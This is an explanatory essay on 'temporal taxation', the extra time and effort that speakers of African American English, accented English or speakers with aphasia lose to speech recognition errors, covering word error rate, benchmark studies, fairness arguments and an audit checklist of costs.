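# Temporal taxation: measuring the extra time and effort that biased speech recognition costs some speakers

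## What temporal taxation is and how recognition errors are counted

Temporal taxation is the extra time that some groups of speakers spend to get the same result as others because of speech recognition errors. A speech recognizer is software that turns speech into text, a task called automatic speech recognition (ASR). Recognizers are used in voice assistants, dictation programs and captioning tools, and they make more mistakes with some people's speech than with others'. Those people repeat themselves, correct the text, or give up and type.

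Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, coined the term "temporal taxation" for the extra time and effort that some speakers spend because speech recognition is biased. In their example, two people place the same pizza order by voice. One finishes in 30 seconds, while the other needs three minutes because the system keeps misrecognizing what they say. Both get their pizza, so the system scores equally well for both on a test that counts completed orders.

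In their conference slides, Choi and Choi replace the pizza with a prescription refill. A speaker of standard American English gets the refill on the first attempt, in 30 seconds. A speaker of African American English, a variety with its own regular grammar and pronunciation, says "I been trying to refill my mama blood pressure medicine since Monday" and gets it on the fourth attempt, after three minutes. A third caller, whose speech has repetitions and broken-off words, has the same trouble but also gets the refill in the end.

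### Word error rate

Audits of speech recognizers mostly leave time out and count wrong words. The usual score is the word error rate (WER). A person transcribes a recording, a program lines up the machine's transcript with the human one, and the auditor counts the words that the machine replaced with others (substitutions, S), the words it left out (deletions, D) and the words it added (insertions, I). The total goes over the number of words the speaker actually said, N:

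WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a customer says "I would like one large pizza with extra cheese please", and the recognizer writes "I would like large pizza with the extra keys please". It has deleted "one", inserted "the" and substituted "keys" for "cheese". Three errors in ten spoken words give a WER of 3/10, or 30%. A perfect transcript has a WER of zero. WER can exceed 100%, because a recognizer can insert any number of words that nobody said.

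The formula counts the three errors in the pizza order equally, although only "keys" is likely to cause a mistake in the order. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) give a two-word example in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*. If someone says "the metrics", the transcripts "metrics" and "the mets" both have a 50% error rate, but only the first keeps the meaning.

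WER also depends on how auditors clean the transcripts before counting errors. They normally remove capitals and punctuation, and often fillers such as "um", from both transcripts. This hardly matters with fluent speakers. Mei and colleagues worked with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. One speaker stumbled over the first word of a sentence ("H- h- he he"), said "um" later on and started the second half twice. An auditor could justify using any of five versions of that sentence, from the verbatim one to "He wanted to, they were having a ball", and each has a different N. The average WER for speakers with aphasia stayed within two percentage points across the versions, but the ranking of products changed. OpenAI's Whisper had a lower WER than Amazon's service with light cleaning and a higher one with heavy cleaning. All six people with aphasia who answered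 the team's question about the versions preferred the most heavily cleaned one.

An auditor must also choose whether to pool all of a group's words and compute one WER, or compute a WER for each recording and average those. In the same study, the second method gave figures four to nine points higher. The gap between speakers with and without aphasia remained with both methods, so a difference between groups within one audit is more reliable than a comparison of raw WERs across two audits.

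### Which speakers get more errors

The best-known evidence comes from Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020). *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* tested recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using 19.8 hours of audio matched for age and gender. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems had a gap of nearly two to one, including Microsoft's, which was the most accurate (27% against 15%). The averages understate how often the software failed. If a transcript with a WER above 50% is useless, the software failed on 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

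The gap was just as large on short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, so Koenecke and colleagues attributed it to the part of the software that interprets sound rather than to its model of vocabulary and grammar. The two sets of interviews came from different research projects in different parts of the country, so recording conditions might explain some of the difference, but the results from Rochester, New York, are evidence against this. The Rochester interviews belonged to the same collection as the other Black speakers', but the speakers used few features of African American English, and their median WER of 20% was close to that of the white Californians.

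Recognizers have improved a lot since then. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, April 2026) benchmarked nine models that anyone can download, several of which use a large language model to turn the audio into text. The main test set was Fair-Speech, about 26,470 recordings of US speakers who all read from the same prompts, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain differences in WER. Black speakers had the highest WER of the seven ethnic groups in all nine models.

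| Model | WER, white speakers | WER, Black speakers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 |
| Whisper-medium | 9.8% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 10.0% | 13.4% | 3.4 |
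| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 |

For eight of the nine models, the difference between Black and white speakers is statistically clear. The exception is Whisper-large-v3, where the gap is small partly because white speakers had the second-highest WER of any group. Asian speakers had 3.3% with the same model. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made the fewest errors with Black speakers, but still three times as many as with white speakers. Ginjala and colleagues tested only read and prompted English. People talking freely to a machine are harder to transcribe, so error rates on real calls are probably higher.

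Newer, larger models are not always more accurate, even within one product family. On a second collection of read sentences, Whisper's WER for Indian-accented English fell from 17.6% with the small model to 13.2% with the medium one, then rose to 19.0% with the large one. About half of the large model's errors were words that nobody had spoken, many of them in phrases repeated in a loop. The same model had a WER of 7.5% for US accents.

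Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied how two speech features affect recognition errors in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. The features were the shortened ending in "tes'" for "test" and the missing "is" or "are" in phrases like "she happy". The missing verb raised the WER of the whole utterance, while the shortened ending mostly caused errors in the word containing it. Bigger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

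Mojarad and Tang also collect evidence on regional accents. Whisper is more accurate on North American accents than on British and Australian ones, and the errors recognizers make on Newcastle English correspond closely to features of the local dialect.

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines whether time alone will close such gaps. They ran 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. For each dataset, they subtracted the WER for a standard accent (mainstream US or southern British) from the WER for the accent that fared worst on average. The mean gap over the period ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount on only two datasets. On one of them, the British and Irish recordings, it widened again over the four most recent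 releases and was back at its historical average by the last.

Speakers with minority accents also face larger setbacks in accuracy when a new system comes out. The worst case was Meta's MMS, released in 2023. For speakers whose first language is Nkore, a language of Uganda, its WER on one set of sentences was 65 points higher than that of the system released just before it. Metzger and colleagues attribute these setbacks to what developers test. Of 61 benchmark tests in the developers' own technical reports, 12 took any account of accent, while mainstream US English was always included.

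The study picks the worst-served accent in each dataset, so the gaps are larger than a typical speaker with a minority accent would experience. The sequence of releases also switches between companies, so a "setback" from one release to the next is what a customer might experience after switching suppliers, not necessarily after installing an update. In one dataset of unscripted speech, a single recording by a member of the research team represents the standard accent. Even with these limitations, the results do not support the idea that the gaps are closing on their own.

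A larger relative gap between native and non-native speakers doesn't necessarily mean that non-native speakers lose more time to errors. *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Roll and Graham, August 2025) tested ten models on more than 300 varieties of English and reported that the relative gap grows as models get better with native speakers. The smallest Whisper model made 244% more errors with non-native speakers than with native ones, and Whisper-medium made 504% more. But a relative gap can grow because the native speakers' error rate is approaching zero. In the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same paragraph, the smallest model had error rates of 3.6% for native speakers and 11.9% for non-native speakers, while the medium model had rates of 1.0% and 4.6%. The ratio rose, but the difference fell from 8.3 percentage points to 3.6. A non-native speaker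 who has to correct each error is better off with the medium model because it makes fewer of them.

Speech recognition often works worst for people with speech disabilities. In the study by Mei and colleagues, WER was 6 to 10 points higher for speakers with aphasia than for a control group on all six commercial services. The transcripts date from October 2023, and current versions may do better. Severity mattered more than the diagnosis itself, with average WER ranging from 11.7% for the mildest type of aphasia in the data to 30.5% for the most severe. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy drops so far for people with moderate to severe speech disabilities that ordinary recognizers are impractical for everyday use.

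### From errors to time

All of these figures show who faces more transcription errors, but they don't measure time. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies by Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), describes lower accuracy for some groups as a "functional tax", which is close to the idea of temporal taxation. Choi and Choi use the term temporal taxation more specifically, for the extra time and effort that some groups must spend to reach the same result as others. The person in the pizza example spends that time and effort repeating the order, watching for mistakes and working out how to say things differently. Choi and Choi consider such a burden a form of disrespect, and on their account an ordinary delay that affects everyone equally would not qualify.

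They name two further harms related to time. One is the disruption of conversational flow. Speakers convey meaning through rhythm, pauses and emphasis, and they lose control of these when they have to stop and correct a machine. The slides show how this might happen to the caller with the prescription. After the system fails to recognize the full sentence, the caller cuts it down to a few key phrases, and finally to separate words in capitals: medicine, refill, mama, blood, pressure, Monday. The caller is no longer speaking in sentences, even if the system then gets every word right.

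The other harm is an imbalance of power over the pace. The system can interrupt and require any number of repetitions, while the speaker cannot pause it, negotiate the terms or ask for another way to complete the task. (The paper's abstract lists the link between speech and identity third, but the body and the conclusion list this imbalance there instead.) Lin and colleagues describe a technical form of the same problem. Voice systems rely on assumptions about how long people pause to detect when a speaker has finished, so someone who pauses mid-sentence for cognitive reasons gets cut off. This can happen even when the recognizer would have transcribed the words correctly, so a good WER on complete recordings does not guarantee that speakers will be able to finish.

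Choi and Choi did not time any callers. The 30 seconds and three minutes are illustrative, and their slides describe the work as "conceptual analysis, not empirical evidence", so an audit should never report the sixfold difference as a finding. The WER studies do support the premise that errors fall unevenly across speakers, but how much time those errors take has to be measured separately. *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition* offers no way to calculate it, and the first formula, in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026), relies on an assumed number of seconds per error.

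The paper proposes three measures in place of a single accuracy score. The first is equity in time to task completion, or whether different groups need the same time to finish the same task. This measure would separate the two pizza customers. The second is preservation of conversational flow, or how far people can speak without stopping to repair something. The third is linguistic labour, the work of changing one's own speech so that the machine understands it. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2021 study by Mengesha and colleagues in which African American users reported adjusting how they talked to be recognized. This labour is easy to miss with the other measures, since a caller who switches to standard English before speaking may finish quickly, with few errors and no interruptions.

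## When extra time counts as unfair

A person with a bad cold and a person who speaks African American English may both have to repeat an order to a voice assistant. If each loses two minutes, most people would call only the second person's loss unfair. An auditor who agrees needs a reason, and that reason also affects what to measure. An auditor who thinks the wrong lies in disrespect has to look at how the developers chose their training data, while one who thinks it lies in the lost time has to measure that time and find out what else the speaker could have done.

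### The argument from disrespect

Choi and Choi begin by distinguishing two senses of "discriminate". In the neutral sense, it means sorting things into classes, as every speech recognizer does when it matches sounds to words using patterns from its training recordings. In the harmful sense, it means sorting in a way that reinforces a social hierarchy. A recognizer seems to discriminate only in the neutral sense, because it doesn't approve or reject people as a lender or a parole board does. Choi and Choi therefore have to explain how its sorting becomes harmful.

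They consider extra time unfair when it involves disrespect. In their example, a recognizer is 95% accurate for speakers of standard dialects and 70% accurate for speakers of African American English. If that gap is systematic and persistent, they argue, it signals that some voices are less worthy of accurate recognition, whether or not anyone intended that message. They find disrespect in practices that an auditor can look for evidence of: developers collect data mainly from standard dialects, companies are not open about the gaps, and already marginalized speakers have to do the work of adapting.

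Choi and Choi next bring in history, using the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice. Hellman (2020) explains it in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* with a life insurance case. Amy is a victim of domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices risk accurately charges her more. Although the insurer did not abuse her, it charges her more because of the abuse, adding a financial harm to the physical one. In general, someone compounds an injustice by acting on it, or on its immediate effects, in a way that makes the harm worse. Choi and Choi apply this to speakers whose dialect has long been stigmatized as "broken English". Recognition errors now also restrict these speakers' access to services.

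The last step is to ask whether people can escape the problem by changing. Choi and Choi distinguish three kinds of traits: those that are visible and fixed, such as race, those that people can change only with difficulty, and temporary ones, such as a hoarse voice during an illness. They place accent and dialect between the fixed traits and the difficult ones. Listeners notice an accent at once, and losing it would be very hard on many speakers because it is part of their identity and their ties to a community. The person with the cold has a weaker complaint because the cold will pass and has no history of stigma.

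Hellman's work supports this argument less than Choi and Choi suggest. Hellman thinks a practice with unequal effects is "far less likely to be demeaning" than one that explicitly classifies people by race or sex. A recognizer's error gap is an unequal effect, since the software does not explicitly classify callers by race. One could accept that the gap compounds an injustice and still doubt that it expresses disrespect.

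The comparison with Amy is also loose. Her insurer uses the abuse to set the price, while a company that trains on whatever recordings it has does not use anyone's past mistreatment as a reason. Hellman's closer parallel is face recognition that works worse on Black faces because its training data contained too few of them. She counts this as a case of injustice only if injustice explains the shortage. An auditor who relies on compounding therefore needs evidence that injustice explains the shortage in speech data too, although Hellman accepts the best available evidence rather than proof. The argument may not cover a foreign accent with no history of injustice behind it, because Hellman leaves open whether compounding a mere misfortune is also wrong. Even a clear case of compounding gives only a moral reason against a practice, which other reasons can outweigh.

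### Grounds that do not depend on disrespect

An auditor who is unsure about disrespect can start from the lost time instead. In *A Précis of Free Time*, Rose (2017) summarizes her book's argument that a just society must distribute free time fairly. She defines free time as the time left after people meet their own basic needs and those of their dependents. People need it for almost anything they choose to do. The right to vote, for example, is of little use to someone who has no time to get to the polls. If justice gives people a claim to the means of using their freedoms, as liberal egalitarians believe, it also gives them a claim to free time.

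Rose thinks fair incomes would not be enough because time and money are imperfect substitutes. Many employees cannot trade pay for shorter hours. Tyssedal (2021) points out in *The Value of Time Matters for Temporal Justice* that people also cannot hire someone else to sleep or undergo medical treatment for them. On this account, a caller who spends three extra minutes refilling a prescription loses three minutes of free time, and nobody has to show that the pharmacy's software was disrespectful.

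*Freeing Up Time* (Goodin, 2017) draws on earlier estimates, by Goodin and three co-authors, of people's "discretionary time", the hours left in a week after the necessary minimum of paid work, housework and personal care. In the United States, people in childless couples with two earners had about 94 such hours, and single parents had 51. Goodin counts unequal access to time-saving technology, such as the washing machine, among the causes of inequality in time. A recognizer that saves time for only some speakers would be another example. But a few minutes on the phone are small compared with a gap of 43 hours a week, and Goodin warns that time-use policies are not the top priority for anyone serious about equality of time.

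These theories give an auditor a reason to treat lost minutes as a real loss, but they don't determine when a gap is too large either. Von Platz (2017), in *Free Time, Freedom, and Fairness*, objects that Rose has not established a claim to a fair share of free time, unless "fair" means only that everyone should receive their due.

Research on administrative burden applies more directly to phone calls. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the costs of dealing with the state into learning, psychological and compliance costs. On an automated phone line, repeating a case number is a compliance cost, working out which phrases the system recognizes is a learning cost, and stress is a psychological cost. In an interview with Thomhave, Moynihan distinguishes burden, which is how people experience rules, from red tape, which concerns the rules themselves. A phone line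 with the same menu for every caller can therefore burden some callers more than others.

A burden does not have to be intentional to count. In *Administrative Burdens and Inequality in Policy Implementation*, Herd, Hoynes and colleagues observe that officials create some burdens deliberately and others by accident, and that burdens fall most heavily on marginalized groups. The concept grew out of dealings with government, but Martin, Delaney and Doyle also apply it to switching insurers and returning goods. It can therefore also cover burdens imposed by a company's voice agent, a system that holds a spoken conversation and carries out tasks for the caller.

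Computing researchers also classify this extra time and effort as a harm. Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, sorted the harms described in the research literature into five types. One is quality-of-service harm, in which a system works worse for people because of their disability, ethnicity, gender or race. Its three forms are alienation, increased labour, and loss of the service or its benefits. Increased labour is the extra time or effort that members of some groups need to make a product work as well for them as for others, and speech recognition is the main example. Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, apply the same category to voice assistants and study the harms that follow from it. The taxonomy gives auditors a recognized name for the extra labour, but it only classifies what researchers have described, so an auditor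 still needs one of the other arguments to explain why that labour is unjust.

### Four objections

People usually choose to use a voice assistant. If they could have typed instead, the lost time looks like a result of their own preference. Philosophers disagree about how much such choices matter. In *Free Time*, a review of Rose's book, Rakowski (2017) is uneasy that she seems to assume workers are not responsible for which jobs they accept. Rose holds that people keep some claim to free time within the occupation they have chosen. On her view, taking a job that involves dictation software does not mean a clerk has agreed to lose half an hour a day to it.

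Even if choice matters a great deal, it does not explain the gap, because speakers in both groups chose the voice channel and only one group spends extra time and effort using it. Choice is a good excuse when the speakers who lose time could easily switch to something that works equally well, but not when they cannot use a keyboard or are calling a line that accepts only speech.

Another objection is that a service may be slower for some speakers and still leave them better off than they would be without it. Suppose human operators used to need four minutes per caller. A new voice agent needs one minute with speakers of the standard accent and three minutes with everyone else. The agent creates a two-minute gap, but all callers save time, and scrapping it would leave all of them worse off. Lippert-Rasmussen raises the general problem in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*.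 If unequal effects were unjust in themselves, justice would have to mean strict equality, which seems to favour "levelling down", or making some people worse off even when nobody gains.

This is a good argument against switching the agent off but a weak one for leaving it as it is, because the company could also close the gap by improving recognition for the slower group. If the operators had needed only two minutes, though, the agent would have made the slower group a minute worse off than before, so an auditor needs to know how long callers took with the service that the recognizer replaced.

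Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that a disadvantage in one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. That might excuse a time gap if the callers who are slowed down are well off in other ways, but it seems unlikely to excuse a company when those callers are Black Americans or people with aphasia.

Recognition errors may not explain all of a measured gap in time. Some people speak slowly, and some have more complicated requests. A caller with aphasia would probably take longer than average even with a patient human operator. The objection is correct for this part of the gap, and an audit should not attribute it to the recognizer.

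Theorists also disagree about whether justice should take account of that time anyway. Goodin would leave the extra time that disabled people need out of general measures and handle it separately, sometimes case by case. Rose (2017), in *Justice and the Resource of Time*, replies that sound policy needs finer data. Well-paid workers who choose to live in the suburbs may commute for as long as low-paid workers who cannot afford to live closer, but more of the low-paid workers' commute is necessary. Similarly, an auditor who adjusts for pace has to ask what causes the differences in pace. If a voice agent cuts callers off when they pause, the repeated attempts are part of the time burden, and adjusting for every difference in pace would hide them.

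The remaining objection is that ten seconds repeating a street name is too small a loss to matter. Choi and Choi reply that the seconds add up, and estimate that a professional with 20 voice interactions a day might lose 30 to 45 minutes daily, or over 180 hours a year. Nobody measured these figures, and the annual total uses the top of the daily range. At 30 minutes a day, the total over 250 working days is 125 hours. Either total would be a serious loss if the assumptions held.

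Adding up the delays can mislead, however. Rose describes a live-in housekeeper who has a fair amount of free time but can do little with it because it comes in short windows between duties. By the same reasoning, scattered seconds are of little use to anyone, so a yearly total overstates their value. But a ten-second repair can also interrupt a longer, useful stretch of time. Tyssedal argues more generally that the value of an hour depends on what a person can do with it, which is a reason to record when delays happen as well as how long they last.

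The total also has to be one person's lost time. A million users who lose three seconds each lose 833 hours altogether, but none of them has much to complain about. An auditor can more easily make the opposite mistake of overlooking the time one person loses across several systems. Someone may use a bank's, a pharmacy's and an employer's speech recognizers in the same week, and each company's audit would find only a few lost seconds. *Towards a Conception of Systemic Discrimination* (Blog of the APA, American Philosophical Association, 2026) makes the related point that looking at discrimination across a whole society can reveal wrongs that an individualized approach cannot.

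### When a gap is hard to excuse

The replies to these objections are most convincing when the speaker has no equally good alternative, runs into the problem repeatedly, has a lot at stake and belongs to a group that is already disadvantaged. Each condition is a matter of degree, and a gap can be unfair without meeting all four.

When a smart speaker plays the wrong song, most users can pick up a phone and tap the right title, and the worst outcome is a minute of the wrong music. The error may happen several times a day to someone from a group with a long history of stigma, so the arguments from disrespect and compounding injustice still apply. But because the lost time is easy to avoid and has minor consequences, a company could reasonably fix more serious problems first.

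Suppose a caller to a benefits phone line has to renew food assistance before a deadline, and the only alternative to the automated system is an hour's wait for a human operator. The caller may ring just a few times a year, so repetition matters less than it does with the smart speaker, but the other conditions matter more. People who need food assistance are already short of money, in some cases partly because of earlier discrimination. A caller who gives up after the fourth attempt may lose the benefit as well as the time. Shelby and colleagues classify losing the benefit separately, as allocative harm, in which a system withholds resources or opportunities from people.

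The circumstances matter more than the type of product. If callers to the benefits line could reach a person within a minute of asking, most of the gap would be excusable. If the music listener were paralysed and could not operate a phone by hand, they would have no equal alternative to the smart speaker, and the company would have a much weaker excuse for the device's errors.

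## Deciding what to count beyond word error rate

An auditor who suspects that a phone line unfairly takes more of some callers' time must decide what to measure. The usual measure in speech research is word error rate (WER). Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, reviewed three years of papers from Interspeech, a speech technology conference, and found 305 that reported speech recognition results. About 87% used WER, and 180 used it alone. Research on what users do about the errors is scarcer. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, found 44 papers on fair speech recognition for that dialect and similar ones. Of these, 31 came from machine learning and language processing, and 11 from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use technology.

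### What WER leaves out

WER gives a missing "the" the same weight as a wrong medicine name. Suppose a patient tells an automated follow-up service "there is some extra bleeding". The transcripts "their is some extra bleeding" and "there isn't some extra bleeding" each have one word in five wrong, for a WER of 20%. A nurse would understand the first despite the mistake, but might cancel a check-up because of the second.

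The "isn't" error is an example from *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well error metrics track clinical danger. Two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with the machine's version of each. Some of the utterances came from real calls after cataract surgery and the rest from mock appointments with a family doctor. The clinicians judged whether each error, if left uncorrected, would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER was only weakly related to their ratings (rank correlation 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match).

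Two of the utterances show why. A patient with shallow breath, asked about swollen lips and a closing throat, reported feeling something in the lips but "not throat". The recognizer wrote "not so" for "not throat", so a reader could no longer tell that the patient had ruled out the more dangerous symptom. The clinicians gave this error their most serious rating, but the WER was 12%. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which the recognizer transcribed as "it's sitting fine actually". The clinicians saw no difference in meaning, but the WER was 33%. Each transcript had two word errors, and the harmless one had a higher WER only because the patient had said fewer words.

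WER also doesn't reflect how many times the user had to try. Suppose two customers both say "please send it to nine Alder Street today". The recognizer drops "please" from the first customer's request, which is one error in eight words, and the order goes through. It transcribes the second customer's "Alder" as "older". That customer repeats the whole sentence twice with the same result, then gives up and types it. The three attempts contain three errors in 24 words, so both customers have a WER of 12.5%.

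Counting seconds misses errors that nobody notices. If the second customer had missed the wrong street name, the order would have taken no longer than the first customer's, and the parcel would have gone astray. An audit that replaced WER with seconds would therefore favor a recognizer whose mistakes are plausible enough to go unnoticed. The audit also has to count the errors that remain when the task is over and sort them by how much they matter.

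### Metrics that take account of meaning

Researchers have tried to fix the first of these problems with semantic metrics, which give more weight to errors that change the meaning. Cheng and colleagues compared two of these metrics with WER and three other word- or letter-based measures. The embedding error rate (EmbER) counts a wrong word as a smaller error if it is close in meaning to the right one. Semantic distance (SemDist) compares the meaning of whole sentences.

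Their examples come from a 69-word paragraph that many speakers read aloud. One recognition result had "this store" for "the store", and another had "plastic snack" for "plastic snake". Each has one wrong word, so both have a WER of 1.4%. EmbER counts the first as a tenth of an error and the second as a full one, and SemDist is almost five times as high for the second. But EmbER discounts only substitutions, so when a recognizer dropped the "a" from "a snack", EmbER counted a full error, the same as for a wrong noun.

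Cheng and colleagues looked for a "diversity tax", which they define as the disproportionate burden on people with marginalized or atypical speech, who have to adapt their pronunciation or keep correcting transcripts to get the same use out of a system as everyone else. This is nearly the same idea as temporal taxation, but they measure it through errors. They ran four recognizers on about 185,000 recordings from five datasets, two of which contain people with speech or language disorders. For each of the six metrics, they fitted a regression, a statistical model that in this case predicts the score from the speaker's age, sex, native language and type of speech (typical or atypical), the length and noisiness of the recording, and the dataset and recognizer used.

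The model explained 4% of the variation in WER and 29% of the variation in EmbER. Cheng and colleagues conclude that EmbER captures a burden that WER misses. They may be right, but the two percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Both include the effects of dataset and recognizer, so speaker and audio traits alone must explain less, and the study doesn't report how much. EmbER also correlated closely with two metrics that don't account for meaning and differ from WER mainly in how they scale the error count, so some of its advantage may come from the scaling.

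More importantly for an auditor, a high percentage shows only that the score depends on the traits in the model, not which group is worse off. In these datasets, recordings of atypical speech were hard for all four recognizers, but those of women and non-native speakers were comparatively easy, so citing the 29% as proof that recognizers fail non-native speakers would get the direction wrong.

Semantic metrics are also only a partial guide to danger. In the clinical study by Ellis and colleagues, the best of them had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the clinicians' ratings, twice that of WER. All 28 metrics, including the semantic ones, gave the "not so" transcript a better score than the harmless one about nausea. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better, agreeing with the final rating in 45 of 50 test cases after Ellis and colleagues tuned its instructions on the clinicians' ratings.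 An auditor could use a similar model to sort the errors that remain at the end of a task, though a benefits office would first need ratings from its own caseworkers.

None of these methods measures time. If the system writes "snack" for "snake", EmbER counts one full error whether the speaker fixed it with a tap or dictated the sentence four times.

### What speakers report doing

The best way to start finding out how recognition errors burden speakers is to ask them. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 people in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. Most were Black, Hispanic or Native American, and all described themselves as speakers of dialects that are underrepresented in speech technology. When a system fails to understand them, 82.8% repeat themselves and 49.8% stop using it. Separately, 36.7% agreed that speaking clearly enough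 takes too much physical effort.

At the three sites that offered a longer list of answers, 73% of participants said they speak louder, 71% said they slow down, and 69% said they finish the task by hand. Across all four sites, 22% said they get another person to operate the device for them.

These figures are useful for deciding what to look for, but an auditor can't use them to estimate how much extra time and effort speakers spend. They are self-reported, and nobody timed anything. They also count everyone who uses a strategy, however rarely, so a person who repeats one command a month counts the same as a person who repeats ten a day. Liang and Wassink recruited through flyers, online advertisements, personal contacts and community centres, so the percentages may not hold for the wider communities. Speakers of mainstream American English also repeat themselves to machines, but the survey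 had no reference group, so it can't show how much less often they do.

The figure for stopping is the easiest to misread, because the questionnaire answer "I just stop using it" could mean putting the phone away for the evening or never touching the product again. Everyone in the sample reported using voice technology regularly, so many probably meant something closer to the first. The sample did not include people who had given up on voice technology for good. The rate also varied widely by site, from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson, but Tucson had only 25 participants.

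An older study gives more detail on what happens after an error. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to keep a video diary of their experiences with voice technology for two weeks. All but two said they change how they talk to get better results. Several described work that counting repetitions would miss. One woman thought she might as well have typed her text, because she was "rereading every word, deleting words, and adding words". Some participants were dissatisfied because they still had to proofread.

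Mengesha and colleagues selected their participants from 1,865 survey respondents, in part because they already believed errors happened because of how they spoke, so the 93% who modify their speech is not an estimate for African Americans in general. This study had no comparison group either, and recognizers have improved since 2021. But the participants described the same kinds of work that turn up in the later survey.

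### A checklist of costs

The table lists seven burdens that an audit should look for. Time is enough to measure the first four and the switch to another channel, but adaptation effort and abandonment also need other units.

| Cost | Unit | Where to observe it | Who may pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Seconds from the appearance of the error to the first reaction; number of errors nobody noticed | Screen recordings, call audio | Speaker, captioner, clerk |
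| Repeating | Extra attempts; seconds they take | Call audio, system logs | Speaker |
| Correcting | Seconds spent editing, spelling out or undoing a wrong action | Keystroke logs, call audio | Speaker, captioner, clerk, clinician |
| Checking | Seconds spent rereading text or listening to confirmations, even when the transcript is right | Screen recordings, confirmation prompts in logs | Speaker, clerk, clinician |
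| Adaptation effort | Extra seconds from slower speech; changes in wording or dialect; effort on a rating scale | The same person talking to a human and to the machine; interviews | Speaker |
| Switching channel | Seconds from the last voice attempt until the user is equally far along elsewhere, including waiting | Linked phone, web and staff records | Speaker, clerk, helper |
| Abandonment | Share of tasks begun and never finished in any channel | Linked records, follow-up calls | Speaker, patient |

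Each second should go into only one row. When a voice agent reads an address back, the caller's time counts as checking. If the address is wrong, the pause before the caller objects counts as noticing, and saying the address again counts as repeating. A second read-back counts as checking again. Having a written rule matters more than the order of the rows, because two people who code the same call under different rules will get different totals for correcting and checking.

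Auditors are most likely to miss the time and effort users spend checking, since users may check even when there are no errors. A user who has learned to distrust a dictation program may proofread every message, including the perfect ones. Confirmation prompts can also take up time when nothing is wrong. Prompts that every caller hears add nothing to the gap between groups. But some voice agents ask for confirmation only when the recognizer's confidence is low, so callers whose speech it recognizes poorly may get more prompts, even on calls where it gets every word right.

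When adaptation effort succeeds, it leaves no repairs to time. It can also distort a burden measured per minute of speech. Suppose someone dictates a message in 60 seconds and spends 12 seconds on repairs, a burden of 12 seconds per minute. If the same person slows down and takes 80 seconds, with the same repairs, the figure falls to 9 seconds per minute, even though the time lost has risen from 12 seconds to 32. Where people slow down for the machine, seconds per completed task are a safer unit. Alternatively, the auditor can divide by the time the message would take at the speaker's normal pace.

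The most direct way to measure that normal pace is to have each participant explain the same request to a person and then to the machine, and compare speed, loudness and wording. Interviews are still necessary, because a recording doesn't show how much the change burdens the speaker. One Gulf Coast participant in Liang and Wassink's survey described putting on "my white voice" for Siri when they needed a result immediately, which a log would record as a quick and accurate command.

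Switching and abandonment are easy to confuse in the records of a single system. A caller who hangs up on the voice agent may have gone to the website, phoned back later or given up. Only a caller who gave up has abandoned the task, and to find out which happened, the company has to link its records or ask the caller. A timed test also needs a rule for scoring abandoned attempts, since they have no completion time.

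### Who pays

Speech recognition errors often waste other people's time as well as the speaker's, and sometimes the speaker loses none. In the diary study by Mengesha and colleagues, one participant's dictated message came out with the opposite meaning, and the recipient, who hadn't used speech recognition, lost a lot of time.

In hospitals, the clinician is usually the first to lose time to speech recognition errors. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review of clinical dictation, cites an evaluation in which the machine's notes had a word error rate of about 7.4%, compared with 0.4% for professional transcription. Many of the errors were serious, such as wrong drug names or measurements. Studies in emergency departments found that dictation took longer than typing and produced more mistakes. A doctor who catches a wrong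 drug name loses a few seconds, but an error that nobody catches may harm the patient.

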